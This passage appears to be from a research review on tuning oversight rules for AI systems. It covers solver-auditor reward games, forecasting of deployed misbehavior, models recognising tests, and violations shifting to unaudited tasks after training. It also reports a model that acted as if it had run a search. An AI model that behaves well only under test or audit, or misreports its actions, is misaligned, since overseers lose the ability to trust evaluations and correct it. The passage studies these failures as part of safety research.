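Economists and AI researchers have tuned rules on simulated followers, mostly for taxation. The AI Economist project (2020) used AI to design taxes that balance equality and productivity. *TaxAgent* (2025) tests a language model as the tax planner in a simulated economy. *LLM Economist* (2025) models taxation as a Stackelberg game between a planner and a population of language-model agents with different personas, and reports tax schedules close to those of a standard economic theory.

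These two newer projects use the responses of simulated agents, which are assumed followers, to guide the choice of tax. The reported results also come from simulated economies, so they do not show how well the taxes would work on people. *LLM Economist* presents its population of 100 agents as a test bed for policies and lists strong assumptions in the simulator among its limitations.

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, did test a tuned rule on people. In their game, four players receive coins and decide how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among them. One player starts with ten coins and the other three with between two and ten each. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate recorded human play, then searched for the rule that would win the most votes from these virtual players.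 New groups of people played under two rules and voted for the one they preferred:

| Rival rule | Vote for the tuned rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Shares in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Shares in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 54.5% |
| The same search, using rational virtual players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 63.3% |

Simulations with the virtual players had also correctly predicted which of the three traditional rules would be hardest to beat. That rule was about as popular as the tuned one when players started with the most unequal numbers of coins.

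The fourth row compares two models of the follower. When the players started with unequal amounts, the search that modeled players as rational produced a rule that paid mostly the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, even the poorer players. When all four players started with equal amounts, the rules found with the two models were about equally popular. The wrong behavior model therefore did harm only in games where it led the search to a bad rule.

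This is good evidence that a learned model of followers can produce a rule that works on new people. Koster and colleagues also added data from these new players to the model and repeated the search, much as a defender might update its model after each season. But the vote shares only compare one rule with another, so they don't measure the gap between the support the virtual players predicted and the support people gave.

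Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) later applied the same approach to a shared resource that players can exhaust. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, they trained neural networks to play like people, used the networks to tune a rule for allocating the resource, and reported that the rule sustained contributions from human participants. The preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), reports 4,952 participants in total. The followers in both studies were people, whereas an AI system might be retrained after the model is fitted and before the rule is tested.

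### Rewards for an AI solver and its auditor

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a tuned oversight rule for AI. One language model, the solver, writes code or declines to answer. Another, the auditor, sees the code and can object by writing a test that the code should fail. A reward profile specifies what each model gains or loses in every possible outcome.

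Their theory shows why it is hard to predict the effect of a penalty. The solver gets r_A for a sound answer and r_M if the auditor catches a bad one, and a bad answer brings it an extra benefit Ω. The auditor gets r_catch for catching a bad answer, and pays r_fp for a false alarm and r_audit for each audit. In equilibrium, neither can gain by changing its behavior, which requires:

Audit rate = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

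Share of sound answers = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

With Ω = 1, r_A = 1 and r_M = −1, the auditor checks half of the answers. Suppose the overseer makes the penalty harsher by setting r_M to −3. If the auditor kept checking half of the answers, the solver would no longer benefit from bad answers and would stop giving them. In the new equilibrium, however, the auditor checks only a quarter of the answers, and the share of sound answers is unchanged. A behavior model fitted while the audit rate was fixed would not predict this. Agarwal and colleagues note that AI systems in training need not settle at this equilibrium. An overseer that commits to the audit rate itself, instead of leaving it to a second system, also avoids this particular problem.

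In the experiment, a program chose repeatedly among eight reward profiles. After each choice, the solver and auditor trained under that profile, and the program measured the results on held-out tasks. The program kept a running estimate of each profile's value and optimized its choice of profile. It did not need a behavior model because it could observe how the systems actually responded after retraining.

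On a separate evaluation, the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. Two fixed reward schemes and a solver trained alone all ended near 60%. Each method had only one training run, so it is unclear how much of the difference another run would reproduce.

The result only partly carried over to 400 new programming tasks. The solver still gave fewer wrong answers, 56.75% compared with 84% under a fixed reward for correctness. But by the overseer's measure of value, the tuned system did worse than both the fixed-reward baseline and the original model, because it declined to answer much more often. The measure may be partly responsible, since the version used during training assigned 0.1 to an abstention and 0.5 to a wrong answer that the auditor caught. An overseer who tuned its rewards on one set of tasks would have been disappointed on another, even though the search used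 real responses.

### Forecasting what a system will do in use

Other researchers have tried to predict, before an AI system's release, how often it will misbehave. They did not use these forecasts to choose among rules, so their results show how large forecasting errors can be before any optimization.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed the last reply and had the new model write it instead. They counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, and compared these rates with the rates after release. Across 60 comparisons from three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehavior are always more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the newest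 model, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's.

The simulation's predictions were more useful when the rate of misbehavior changed. They got the direction right in 84% of cases where the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. For the kinds of misbehavior that a standard set of difficult prompts also covered, the simulation was right in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the prompts.

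The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was in how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error seems to have come from differences between the simulated software and the real product. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

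Rare violations are a further difficulty because 200 runs will usually contain none. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability p that each query produces a harmful answer, even if none has appeared, and then extrapolate from the riskiest queries. In their method, −log p for the worst query shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has p = 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has p = 1%. The factor is then two thirds, so the worst query in 10,000 should have p of about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

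Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. That accuracy is useful for spotting a danger, but far too rough for choosing between rules with violation rates of 3% and 5%. The forecasts also depend on the ten highest scores in the test, so an overseer that tested many rules would probably favor one whose ten riskiest queries happened to look safe. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens if the distributions differ.

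### Tests that the system can recognize

A fresh test corrects for luck only if the system behaves in the test as it would in use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to recognize most of the tests by obvious cues such as exam-style questions. The share of simulated deployments it classified as tests was much closer to the share for real conversations.

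Other studies find weaker recognition of tests. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, and 24 did better than chance. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so chance is 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, and people scored 0.819. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites earlier scores of up to 0.83 for frontier models, and up to 0.95 when the records showed AI agents at work.

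A system that can recognize tests will not necessarily act differently in them. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap above 1% between how often they complied with requests when they appeared to be under observation and when they did not. It also cites evidence that models that mention being tested behave much the same as those that do not. Williams and colleagues, however, report that reasoning about the test appeared to affect the model's decisions more often in alignment evaluations than in simulated deployments. Whether test recognition changes behavior probably depends on the model and the test.

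Counting such remarks is also an incomplete check. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a new model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in real use. The rates were similar except in tests of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. The report cautions that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined.

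The next example shows how this could affect a violation rate. Suppose a system violates a rule in 1% of the runs it believes are tests and in 10% of the others. The shares in the second column are based on the results for GPT-5.2. For simulated deployment, the share is the highest value consistent with those results.

| Where the overseer measures | Runs that the system takes for tests | Violation rate |
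|---|---|---|
| Traditional test | 99% | 1.1% |
| Simulated deployment | 14% | 8.7% |
| Real use | 5.4% | 9.5% |

If the overseer repeats the traditional test with a million new runs, it will only become more certain of the 1.1%. Nayan and colleagues describe compliance in such tests as an optimistic upper bound on compliance in use.

Choosing among rules makes this worse. Suppose the system commits violations in 4% of runs under one rule, both in tests and in real use, while under another it does so in 1% of tests but 6% of real use. The overseer will choose the second rule, which will also look better in a fresh test. With many candidates, the overseer will tend to choose rules that improve behavior only in tests. The effect resembles that of an attacker who pretends while the defender is learning, but it can arise without any intent if training has led the system to behave differently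 in tests and in real use.

### A system that changes after the rule is set

An overseer may also test one version of a system and deploy another. Suppose a rule audits the longest 20% of tasks. When the overseer tests the system, it commits violations in 5% of both long and short tasks, and a fresh test confirms this. The developer then trains the system further, penalizing the violations that audits find. The violation rate might fall to 1% on long tasks but rise to 8% on the unaudited short ones. The overall rate would then rise to 6.6%, but an overseer who relied on the audits would see a large improvement.

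The fresh test was accurate when the overseer ran it, but it measured a follower that had not yet adapted to the rule. The repeated games showed that poachers also adapt, but an AI developer can replace the whole population of followers in a day. To address this, Agarwal and colleagues measured each reward profile after training under it and gave less weight to older measurements.

Estimates can go out of date even without a new model. For a typical kind of misbehavior, Williams and colleagues found more variation within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the models' standing instructions and other adjustments may explain part of the variation within a deployment.

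### Remedies that may carry over

Researchers have not yet tested the remedies from patrol planning on tuned oversight rules, so their value here is a matter of inference.

Fresh tests and shrinkage should work well against luck in choosing the rule, because an overseer can usually run enough tests. About 1,500 runs per rule would give it an 80% chance of detecting the difference between violation rates of 5% and 3%. The overseer would have to repeat the test after every change to the rule or the system. If the system will train under the rule in practice, the overseer would also have to let it do so before testing.

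Simulated deployment should reduce test recognition. However, the replayed conversations took place under the old rule, so they will not show whether the new rule changes what users ask or how long tasks take, just as patrol records do not show responses outside the exposed attack surface.

Randomized trials in real use look more promising for AI systems than for parks. An overseer could apply different rules to randomly chosen copies of the same system and compare their violation rates. Unlike patrols in neighboring areas, separate copies need not affect each other. But if the developer trained all the copies on their combined records, each copy would respond to every rule in the trial. The overseer would also need to audit a random sample of work in the same way under every rule. Otherwise, a rule with fewer audits could appear to have fewer violations.

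An uncertainty penalty based only on the number of test runs would not account for differences between tests and real use. The overseer could instead base the penalty on the size of its past forecast errors. If it already knows how often its current rule is violated in real use, it could switch to a new rule only when the predicted improvement is larger than those errors. This would reject some good rules, and it would still fail if the next system's behavior in real use differed from its behavior in tests by more than earlier systems' had.
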